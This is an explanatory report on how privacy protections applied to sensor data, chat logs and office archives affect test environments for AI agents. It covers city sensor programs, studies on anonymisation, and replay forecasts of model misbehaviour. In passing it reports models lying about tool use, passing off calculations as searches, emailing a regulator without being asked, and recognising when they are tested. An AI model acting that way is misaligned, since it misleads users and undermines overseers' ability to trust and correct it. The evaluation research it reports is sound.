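The software behind a digital twin compares its predictions with sensor readings. If 30 simulated cars pass a junction in five minutes but the real counter records 42, the software adds cars and adjusts its estimate of where they came from. Where there are no sensors, the software can only estimate traffic. *Measuring Cities with Software-Defined Sensors* (Catlett, Beckman and colleagues, 2020) describes Chicago's Array of Things, a research network that had about 130 sensor nodes in a city of nearly 600 square kilometres, or one for every 4.6 square kilometres.

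A tester can replay a recorded sensor stream to an agent that only watches. If the agent controls the traffic lights, a replay doesn't work, because the recorded cars keep driving when the agent turns a light red. The tester instead uses the stream to set up simulated cars and pedestrians, and converts their movements into the sensor readings the agent would see.

### Leaving out a sensor

The surest way to protect privacy is not to collect the data. The Array of Things team considered detectors for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices but rejected them, partly because people would be uneasy about a system that could contact their phones. The team also expected the counts to be biased towards people who own connected devices, so the city probably lost little useful data on foot traffic.

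It did lose the connection between one place and another. Suppose 300 people enter a park by the north gate and 300 by the east gate, and 300 leave by each of the south and west gates. Like the totals in the flood example, these counts are not linked to each other. They do not show how many people went from each entrance to each exit, which an agent needs to know if it has to redirect people when the south gate closes. A detector that recognised the same phone at two gates would help, but it could also be used to follow the phone's owner.

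### Sending only counts

Another option is to analyse images inside the device and send only the results. *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (San Diego City Attorney's Office, 2020) gives the example of a red Subaru driving past one of the city's camera-equipped streetlights. The data sent to the city's cloud show only the vehicle's size, speed and direction, and the time it passed.

An agent looking for a missing person's red Subaru could not be tested on such data. The data also covers only the categories someone has chosen for the software to count. If the software counts wheelchair users as ordinary pedestrians, everyone in the simulation may cross the road at the same speed. An agent that gives wheelchair users too little time to cross would then pass the test.

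The report's claim that these records contain no personally identifying information seems too confident. If a single car passes six streetlights at four in the morning, its six records are easy to connect. A neighbour who heard the car leave could find out where it went. The city published the records on an open platform and, according to the report, kept them indefinitely.

Analysing images on the device does not limit what the software may infer from them. Catlett and colleagues suggest that newer nodes could help researchers study stress, mood or fear from the way people move and speak. A node could delete every image and still report these inferences.

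### Blurring faces and number plates

Blurring leaves the rest of the image intact, and it seems to have almost no effect on how well detectors trained on the images find distant people. *R-LiViT* (2025) tested this on a dataset from three German road junctions, recorded with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground. The researchers blurred 5,122 faces, number plates and other identifying marks by hand. They trained three object detectors on the original images and again on the blurred ones, then tested both versions on original images. The scores below are for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

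| Detector | Trained on originals | Trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.65 | 37.55 |
| YOLOv8 | 34.59 | 34.67 |
| RT-DETR | 31.88 | 31.29 |

The largest difference, 0.59 points, is smaller than the variation between training runs of the same detector. However, the experiment shows only that blurred images are good enough for training. *R-LiViT* did not measure how well a model that learned from clear images interprets blurred ones, which an agent might have to do in a test environment. The detectors also only had to find people, and an agent that has to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed an approaching bus may need to see the pedestrian's face.

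The performance loss grows with the share of the image that is hidden. Earlier studies reviewed in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) found little effect where faces were small, a significant loss on a dataset with larger faces, and severe losses when researchers anonymised whole bodies. Hiding people can also make objects next to them harder to detect. In *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025), detectors still found most other objects but had trouble with bicycles and motorcycles, because their riders overlap them. This would affect an agent meant to protect cyclists more than one that counts buses.

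Automatic blurring also misses some faces and number plates. The system in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) found 570 of 610 number plates in the researchers' own driving data, which left 7% legible. Without its dedicated face detector, it found only 263 of 349 faces. With that detector and no minimum face size, it found 340 but also mistook 675 other things for faces. A developer can therefore hide more faces by accepting more false detections, but the extra blurring may cover something the agent needs to see.

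People who prepare a dataset may see the images before they are blurred. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset from city traffic cameras, blurred its images only after volunteers had labelled them, so that the labels for small objects and similar types of vehicle would be accurate. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers Indian traffic, also blurred its images after labelling, including the camera names and times printed on them. Removing those details does not affect a program that learns to recognise a rickshaw, but a developer cannot use an image to update a digital twin without knowing where and when it was taken.

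### A two-minute surge in a 15-minute count

Adding up pedestrian counts over longer intervals makes it harder to pick out one person on a quiet street, but it can also hide a dangerous crowd on a busy one. Suppose a tunnel at a railway station can safely carry 120 people a minute. On a normal evening, 60 people a minute pass through, or 900 in a quarter of an hour. One evening a train is late, and 180 people a minute enter the tunnel for two minutes, while 45 a minute use it for the other 13. The quarter-hour total is 13 × 45 + 2 × 180 = 945, only 5% above normal, even though the flow briefly exceeded the safe limit.

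A safety agent should close the entrance when the rate exceeds 120. The next table shows the data it would receive if the surge fell within a single reporting period.

| Counts sent every | Highest rate in the counts | Would the agent react? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 180 a minute | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 99 a minute | No |
| 15 minutes | 63 a minute | No |

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. The quarter-hour total is only 5% above normal, and chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in 15, even if people arrived independently of each other. The total would also arrive too late. If the surge lasted from minute 6 to minute 8, the agent would receive the total seven minutes after the surge ended.

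The problem is worse if the live agent will receive counts every 30 seconds, as the Array of Things nodes typically sent them, but the test developer has only an archive of 15-minute totals. The natural way to simulate the tunnel is to spread the total evenly, sending 63 people through every minute. This simulation has no surges, so an agent that cannot handle one scores as well as an agent that can. The developer could add invented surges, but the archive does not show how often surges happen or how large they get.

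Sending counts in batches doesn't necessarily merge them. San Diego's streetlights sent data every five minutes, but the City Attorney's example suggests that the data included a separate time for each passing vehicle. A live agent would receive such data late, but a developer could still use it to reconstruct a surge for a test.

A city can show surges without publishing every 30-second count. The sensor could report the number of people in the busiest minute, 180, along with the total of 945. The noise added for a single release with ε = 1 would hardly distort the peak count. But this count would not show whether two crowds had met head-on in the tunnel.

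Catlett and colleagues propose a more flexible solution, in which a node learns what is normal and measures more often when something unusual happens. If there are normally fewer than five pedestrians at three in the morning and the node detects 50, it could start analysing how the crowd moves. This would preserve data on the events that a safety test needs most, but the city would also record vigils and protests in more detail than ordinary traffic.

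### Deleting the recordings

San Diego's streetlights overwrote their video after five days. If a flood blocked a road and nobody saved the footage in time, a developer could not use it to recreate what drivers did. Developers also could not run better software on the old video, for instance to count electric scooters that the original program had ignored. This loss matters most for agents that have to recognise rare events or slow changes. The traffic counts, which the city kept for years, are enough for an agent that manages ordinary traffic.

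The footage left after a deletion rule is applied is a biased sample. San Diego's police copied video they needed as evidence. Of the first 246 cases in which they asked for it, 79 were traffic incidents such as fatal collisions, and most of the others were crimes such as homicides and robberies. Even if the police shared this video with developers, a city simulated from it would be far too violent. Developers could use it to create realistic dangers for a stress test, but not to estimate how often those dangers occur.

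### Chicago's list of permitted uses

The Array of Things team began discussing privacy with residents in 2014, before the first installations in 2016. Privacy lawyers and civil liberties groups reviewed the draft policy, and the public had six months to comment. The team published a list of everything it did with images and sound, rather than a list of prohibited uses of the cameras. This excluded any use not on the list, including uses that nobody had thought of.

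The hardware supported this policy. Each node contained two computers. Researchers' programs ran on the first, which could send its results only to the second. The second computer checked the results and transmitted them. Staff reviewed each program before it could run.

Under the Array of Things policy, nodes would delete images after analysing them, except those needed to test and improve the software. According to Catlett and colleagues, a node typically saved one image every 15 minutes, which makes 96 a day, or about 12,500 across 130 nodes. The project publicly answered "No" to the question of whether the nodes would collect information about individuals, although some of these images must have shown people. The University of Chicago owned the images, and the city had no special access to them. Academics had to sign an agreement to use them.

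A company could therefore have used the published counts, but not the images, to build a test environment. The images would not have helped much with crowd surges, because taking one picture every 15 minutes gives only about a 13% chance of catching a two-minute surge.

A national project called Sage has since replaced the Chicago project. According to Bisnow's *High-Tech Sensors Could Change The Game For Developers And Community Groups*, the Chicago nodes were built to last about two years, and some were no longer useful after almost six. University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *From wildfires to bird calls* reports that Sage has deployed more than 100 nodes across the United States. Researchers use those in Chicago to study the urban climate.

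### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's council unanimously approved the city's sensors in December 2016, as part of a contract for energy-saving streetlights. The plan was to put sensor nodes on about 4,200 lights. The City of San Diego (2018) told residents in a fact sheet that the nodes would give them access to "anonymous data".

The police first requested footage in August 2018, while investigating a killing, and by January 2020 they had requested it in more than 200 investigations. The department's written procedure dates from March 2019, seven months after the first request. The police called the cameras a "game changer" and said they had helped solve more than 100 crimes. Some footage also cleared people of blame, including a driver whose wife had died in a collision.

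Accounts differ on whether the city had agreed to this. The City Attorney's Office pointed out that the council's ordinance mentioned public safety and that the contract mentioned access to photos and video. But Voice of San Diego reports that officials had presented the devices as a way to study weather and traffic, and that fighting crime never came up. These accounts can both be true, because the documents allowed a use that most residents had no reason to expect.

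The new use was possible because the video was stored for five days. The nodes converted their recordings into data every five minutes, so counting traffic did not obviously require keeping the video for days. The City Attorney's Office noted that the city could set the storage time to zero. If the city had done so from the start, the police would have had no recordings to request.

In 2020 San Diego's mayor ordered the sensors and cameras on 3,200 streetlights turned off until the city had a surveillance ordinance, according to Cities Today's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*. The dispute was about police use of video, but the order also covered the traffic sensors, so a digital twin that depended on them would have lost its data.

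In 2022 the council passed the ordinance, which required public meetings and a council vote for each surveillance technology. EFF, a digital-rights group, says the council later cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions. In August 2023 the council approved a new system of 500 streetlight cameras, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports. This time the cameras were openly meant for investigating crimes, and the system included number-plate readers, which the city had said the old streetlights did not have.

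Objections continued after the use was openly approved. In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) said that the police and Flock, the plate-reader company, were not complying with the ordinance. It recommended that the city stop using the readers until the police had corrected their annual report on them. In December the council voted 6 to 2 to keep the cameras and 5 to 3 to keep the plate readers (KPBS, 2025). The next day, two council leaders asked the police to look for other suppliers. LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, wrote that a "significant shift at the federal level" since 2023 had made residents worry about the safety of the data. The same records now posed a greater threat because of who might obtain them.

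The public then learned that the police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said its rules allowed this. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025) does list internal personnel investigations among the permitted uses of the streetlight cameras. As in 2016, the documents allowed more uses than many people had understood.

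On 16 November 2026, San Diego's city council voted 7–0 to end the use of plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw permission for the cameras, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access. The city will have the data deleted, except for records already saved as evidence, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article that PANA, which campaigned against the cameras, reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026) reports that the city will remove the plate-reader cameras by 1 February 2027.

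Other Californian cities had similar disputes in 2026. In January, Santa Cruz voted 6–1 to end its contract with Flock after reports that outside agencies had accessed plate data for federal law enforcement (Santa Cruz Local, *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock*, 2026). In March, San Jose kept its plate readers but scaled back parts of the system; Mountain View had already ended its contract (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026).

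Testing an AI agent would be another use for data that a city collected to manage traffic. This use is much less intrusive than a police search if the developer receives only counts. With stored video, residents would have to trust the testers, and anyone who later gained access to the test environment, to use the video only for testing.

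## How the choice of data changes an agent's test results

Detail that privacy protection removes from a test environment matters to a tester only if it changes what the tested agent does. The argument that protected environments give misleading scores has three premises:

- Agents react to details of their setting.
- Privacy protection removes some of the details they react to.
- The resulting change in scores is large or uneven enough to cause a wrong decision.

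There is strong evidence that agents react to their setting. The evidence for the other two premises is much weaker, and some evidence counts against them.

### Same agent, different setting

The clearest experiments keep the agent the same and change only the simulated person it talks to. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.5 handle 375 customer-service tasks for a phone company, an airline, a shop and a bank. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven language models played the customer, and on the shop tasks it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer, but chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. In a similar experiment, Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of almost 9 percentage points between two Claude models playing the customer.

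A detail can also change what an agent does without changing its score. Some of Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers gave their name and phone number before the agent asked, despite instructions to wait. The agent succeeded about as often with these customers, but it made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. A tester who wanted to know whether the agent asks callers for the right information would have learned little from those conversations.

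In safety tests, a more realistic setting can make a model look either better or worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the users and software that the tested model deals with. In the adapted version, the inventing model drafts several possible next steps, a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial, and the test continues with the most convincing draft. This raised the concerning-behaviour scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered GPT-5.5's score.

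The models differed because they misbehaved in different situations. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it discovered wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. In the realistic scenarios, it could reach someone and reported the problem internally. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests in the original tests, but went along with harm that was part of routine work. The realistic scenarios also strayed further from their assigned subjects, although GPT-5.5's score fell even in those that stayed on subject.

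An unrealistic test can therefore be either too strict or too lenient. The details that mattered in these experiments were how a customer talks and whether a responsible person is available. A data holder can delete names and addresses without changing either.

### Replacing names with labels

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, came closest to measuring whether privacy protection removes details that matter. They gave five language models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once in the original wording and once after software had replaced names, places and other possible identifiers with numbered labels. Every mention of London in a text might become "location 1", and every mention of Berlin "location 2". The software put the original names back into the answers before grading.

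The next table shows the average scores over all eleven benchmarks and the scores for RGB, in which models have to find answers in retrieved documents.

| Model | RGB, original | RGB, labels | Average, original | Average, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
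| Teuken-7B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

On RGB, GPT-4o mini was 17 points ahead of Gemma with the original text and 7 points behind it with labels. A tester who used the protected version to choose a model for searching case notes would probably choose the wrong one. However, the ranking of the five models by average score across all the benchmarks did not change. RGB also accounts for most of the average loss; on the other ten benchmarks, the models lost between 0.3 and 3.2 points on average.

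The better models' scores generally fell more on protected data. Deußer and colleagues suggest that capable models make more use of specific names. If so, a protected test would underrate the best agents the most. But part of the pattern arises simply because Teuken's scores on two benchmarks were close to zero to begin with and could not fall much.

The number of names in a text did not predict how much scores fell when the names were replaced. MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, has about 67 names and other identifiers per question, almost as many as RGB, but replacing them with labels hardly affected scores. The kind of protection mattered more. In a separate comparison on MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 when the software replaced each name with only a category, such as "city", and 0.52 when it replaced every name with the same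 blank marker.

We would expect this if the model needs to keep track of who did what. Numbered labels let a reader tell the caller from the patient in an emergency call, but identical blanks make them indistinguishable. Part of the drop may come from the grading, because the software could not put the right names back after replacing them with identical blanks. Numbered labels also protect privacy the least of the three methods, since they are only a form of pseudonymisation.

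Some of the losses came with no gain in privacy. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and a model then chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, it deleted all but one of the possible answers, so a model that had previously answered wrongly got it right. Four of the five models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because the labels replaced names that the models associated with false claims. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

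These results show that removing identifiers can change how models rank on a task that depends on those identifiers, but not how often this happens with agents. The models date from 2024 and answered questions without tools, whereas an agent might be able to look up missing information or ask for it.

### OpenAI's forecasts from de-identified conversations

OpenAI's replays test more directly whether protected data give misleading results, because the company compared the results with real use. Williams and colleagues took randomly chosen, de-identified ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model rewrite the replies. Another language model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. The share of replies with each kind served as the forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released,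 the same checker examined its replies to real users.

One purpose of the forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a set of hard prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

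The gap is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no prompt made any of the models fail, so there was no change whose direction they could predict. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome for only one release, GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases. The replays got all four right.

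The replays did not predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. If neither method were better, the replays would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

The next table gives four of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means passing off browser calculations as searches.

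| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays clearly showed that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools more often. For calculator hacking, they predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed a lot, and did worse mainly for those whose rate changed little. However, a tester does not know before the release which behaviours will change.

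For most behaviours, the errors were much smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, so for a forecast of 15 cases, the real rate would typically be about 10 or 22. The company used the method again for GPT-5.5, whose system card describes estimates of forbidden content on de-identified user traffic.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can give the wrong rate because its conversations are out of date or because its environment differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Because these conversations were up to date, any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. They then compared this replay with the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment, so any difference between the two replays had to come from the older conversations.

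The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays ran the model through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this mismatch.

This helps testers whose data is slightly old, but it does not show how much privacy protection affects the results. In live use, GPT-5.4 answered the users' original messages, while in the replay it answered messages without identifiers. Any effect of removing identifiers on its replies would be part of the environment error, mixed with the effects of every software fault. The median error of 1.5× suggests that this effect is usually modest, unless other errors cancelled it. But most of the 20 behaviours have little to do with who the user is. An agent that has to find a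 patient's record by name would depend on identifiers much more.

The real rates used to check the forecasts come from the same filtered traffic as the forecasts themselves, which excludes business accounts and conversations with attachments. A forecast could therefore match the measured rate perfectly and still be wrong about the conversations that OpenAI left out.

A replay can also miss failures because they are rare. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if nobody removes any detail, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

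Newer conversations might reduce the remaining errors. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which would mean accessing users' data again before every release.

### Do models notice the test?

Protected data could also make test results misleading if it looks artificial. In OpenAI's experiment, however, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read complete transcripts classed only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests. It classed nearly all transcripts from traditional tests that way.

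The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. The models' written reasoning showed a similar pattern. In two groups of traditional safety tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about being observed or graded in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

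Software had removed identifiers from both the real and the replayed conversations, so the near-identical rates do not show whether the removal makes a conversation look like a test. The low rates are better evidence that it does not, because GPT-5.2 would otherwise have classed far more than 5% of the conversations as tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between tests that a model recognises by the task and tests that it recognises by the environment. The researchers started from logs of their colleagues' work at the UK AI Security Institute with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model summarised each task, and the tested model then carried it out in an imitation of Claude Code, where another model simulated the user and the tools. Three Claude models from 2025 had to identify which of two transcripts came from a test.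 The best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

This is encouraging for privacy, because a short summary can leave out most of the personal detail in a log. The institute still needed the real logs to write the summaries and to compare the results with. When the task gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they recognised the test much more easily. Weaker privacy protection would not solve that problem, because agents have rarely done such work in reality and there are few records to copy.

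Newer models are better at telling invented scenarios from real ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked each model to compare simulated transcripts with real ones. Opus 4.8 picked the simulated transcript as more realistic 2% of the time before the researchers improved the simulations and 7% afterwards. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 10% to 26%. Perfect imitations would be picked 50% of the time. Models seem to recognise tests more by their strange tasks and formats than by missing names, although none of these studies checked whether conspicuous labels such as "location 1" help models recognise a test.

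### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's test environment has to respond to actions as well as messages. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other services hundreds of times in one session. Testers can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might leak data or damage something, and the test is meant to find out whether it would.

Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools instead. To measure how realistic the result was, they showed another model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% of a perfect imitation, after they gave the simulator four kinds of company data:

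- the original session, so that it could repeat or adapt the responses that the earlier agent had received
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to the company's network services and connected applications

Each addition the researchers tested on its own made the simulation more convincing. They used only the employee sessions for which they had the complete code. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates.

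This is the best evidence that withholding private data makes an agent's environment less realistic. The 11.6% roughly corresponds to a tester who can read a session up to the last request but can't access the systems behind it. But the experiment withheld entire sources of data and did not measure the effect of a company sharing them with the names removed. A simulation that another model classifies as real may still produce different scores from the real environment, and a basic simulation may be good enough for some purposes.

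The database also creates a privacy problem. Even if the tested session has been cleaned of sensitive text, a simulated response might contain text from a colleague's session. Testers without such records would have to get them elsewhere, for instance by buying a company's old office archive.

### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside testers cannot use OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, and the users explicitly agreed to have their conversations published without identifying information. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these chats, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

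The average error with WildChat data was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× with recent OpenAI conversations. When WildChat was used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the prediction was correct in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside tester could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly how common a problem is, but would often be wrong about which model misbehaves less.

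In a companion post to the paper, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report larger errors. They say some numbers differ because they analysed more models.

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Behaviours tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.6× |
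| The same, if the checker cannot see the model's reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

The last row matters to outsiders because AI companies generally do not show them a model's full reasoning. In both analyses, the average error was only moderately larger without access to the reasoning.

The post also reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× for misaligned behaviour, since that group contains only eight behaviours, including these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, with a few enormous errors dominating the larger one. The larger figure is good evidence that WildChat works much worse for agents, but not that a typical forecast is off by a factor of 37.

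The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the chats predate this behavior. Old data can expose a new fault if ordinary questions trigger it.

The source of the data may matter very little for a broad ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the results with published scores from Petri, whose scenarios are entirely artificial. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. If this held for agents, testers could compare them without using anyone's records.

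Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. Both methods may mainly detect common faults, such as making things up, that newer models show less often. The comparison also includes models from several companies and generations, which are easier to tell apart than similar models. When they ranked only OpenAI's models, one behaviour at a time, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. Testers still need better data to tell which of two similar agents is more likely to lie about its tools.

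### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary ε or the strength of redaction and measure how AI agents' scores or rankings change. Deußer and colleagues varied the method of redaction, but only for one model that answered questions. Wang and colleagues varied how much text they masked in agents' tasks, but they masked it at random, which is not a privacy method.

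The comparison between WildChat and OpenAI's conversations does not show how much privacy protection reduces accuracy either. Both datasets lack identifying information, so they do not represent weak and strong protection. WildChat is also years older, its chats are simpler, and people who agree to publication may avoid sensitive subjects. The increase in error from 1.75× to 2.44× combines all these differences. It is a useful estimate of how much accuracy an outside tester loses by relying on public chats.

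A company that already runs replays could do the experiment without releasing any data. It could prepare several versions of the same recent sessions: the originals, one with numbered labels, one with blanks, and artificial sessions generated under differential privacy at several values of ε. It could then test the same agents on each version with the same simulated tools, and compare their scores and failure rates with those in real use. Some tasks should depend on personal details, such as finding the right patient among several with similar names, because a test for hateful replies would probably show little effect at any level of protection.

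## When law and consent allow personal records in a test environment

A developer without office records can now buy another company's. Startups that are closing down sell their emails, chat messages, task lists and code to AI companies and their suppliers, who build simulated offices from them. Most buyers want to train agents in these offices, but testers can also evaluate agents there. Protecting privacy in these archives is hard because a single email may concern its sender, its recipient and a customer, none of whom expected it to end up in a simulation.

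### What an old office costs

SimpleClosure, a US firm that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for such data in April 2026. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites a Forbes report from that time that the firm had processed nearly 100 deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Heise's *Lucrative internal data*, which draws on the same report, gives a total of more than $1 million. If the total was not much higher than that, most sellers received close to $10,000.

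By October the marketplace had handled over 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its documents and messages.

Some offers are much higher. Mercor, which supplies data to AI labs, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger company. Warmly's founder refused, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), WIRED saw pitches in which brokers offered companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million.

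The best-known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the data in August with a $10 million bid. Early reports mentioned 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing in November put the figures at about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. Reading one per second without a break would take a person 81 years, so software has to do nearly all the work of removing personal details.

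SimpleClosure says that it helps startups work out which data they can sell and that it removes personally identifiable information. The terms for the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google are more detailed. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November, after Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the flight attendants' union, must review the rest after it is de-identified, and Google promised not to re-identify anyone. Broderick (2026) reports in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* that the sale also includes booking and frequent-flyer information.

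### Why names are hard to replace

Office work leaves records in several places. The Chinese article gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows the fix. A developer can turn these records into a test by giving an agent the ticket and checking whether the agent solves the problem.

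Suppose Maria filed the ticket, and a Slack message shows that someone merged her account with Ana's. The agent has to separate the accounts, and whether it can depends on how the developer hides the names.

| Method | Ticket | Slack message | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | Maria can't log in | I merged Maria's account with Ana's | Yes |
| One code per person | P17 can't log in | I merged P17's account with P42's | Yes |
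| New codes in every message | P17 can't log in | I merged P58's account with P91's | No |
| Blanks | ___ can't log in | I merged ___'s account with ___'s | No |

Using one code per person is hard because the software has to recognise that Maria, M. Lopez, the username mlopez and "our new accountant" are the same person, and that Maria in sales is someone else. If it gets this wrong, the agent may fail a task that was solvable in the real office.

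Consistent codes also make each mistake more harmful. Suppose the software finds 99% of all names, and Maria's occurs 300 times. It will miss three on average and has a 95% chance of missing at least one. If a missed name is in a message that is clearly about P17, a reader can recognize Maria in the other messages that use that code. If every message used new codes, the reader would learn only what that message says.

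Maria may be identifiable even if the software makes no mistakes, because each additional detail, like each point in a trajectory, leaves fewer people who match. P17's messages might show that she ran the Denver office from May 2021 to June 2023, and her public career profile might give the same dates. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) warn that someone could re-identify Spirit's employees by combining de-identified records with emails and other documents about the same person.

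A reasonable compromise is to give each person the same code throughout a task and change it between tasks. Maria could be P17 in the login problem and P802 in a dispute over an invoice, so a mistake in one would not directly expose her in the other. This would not work for tests where an agent spends weeks in the same office and has to remember its colleagues.

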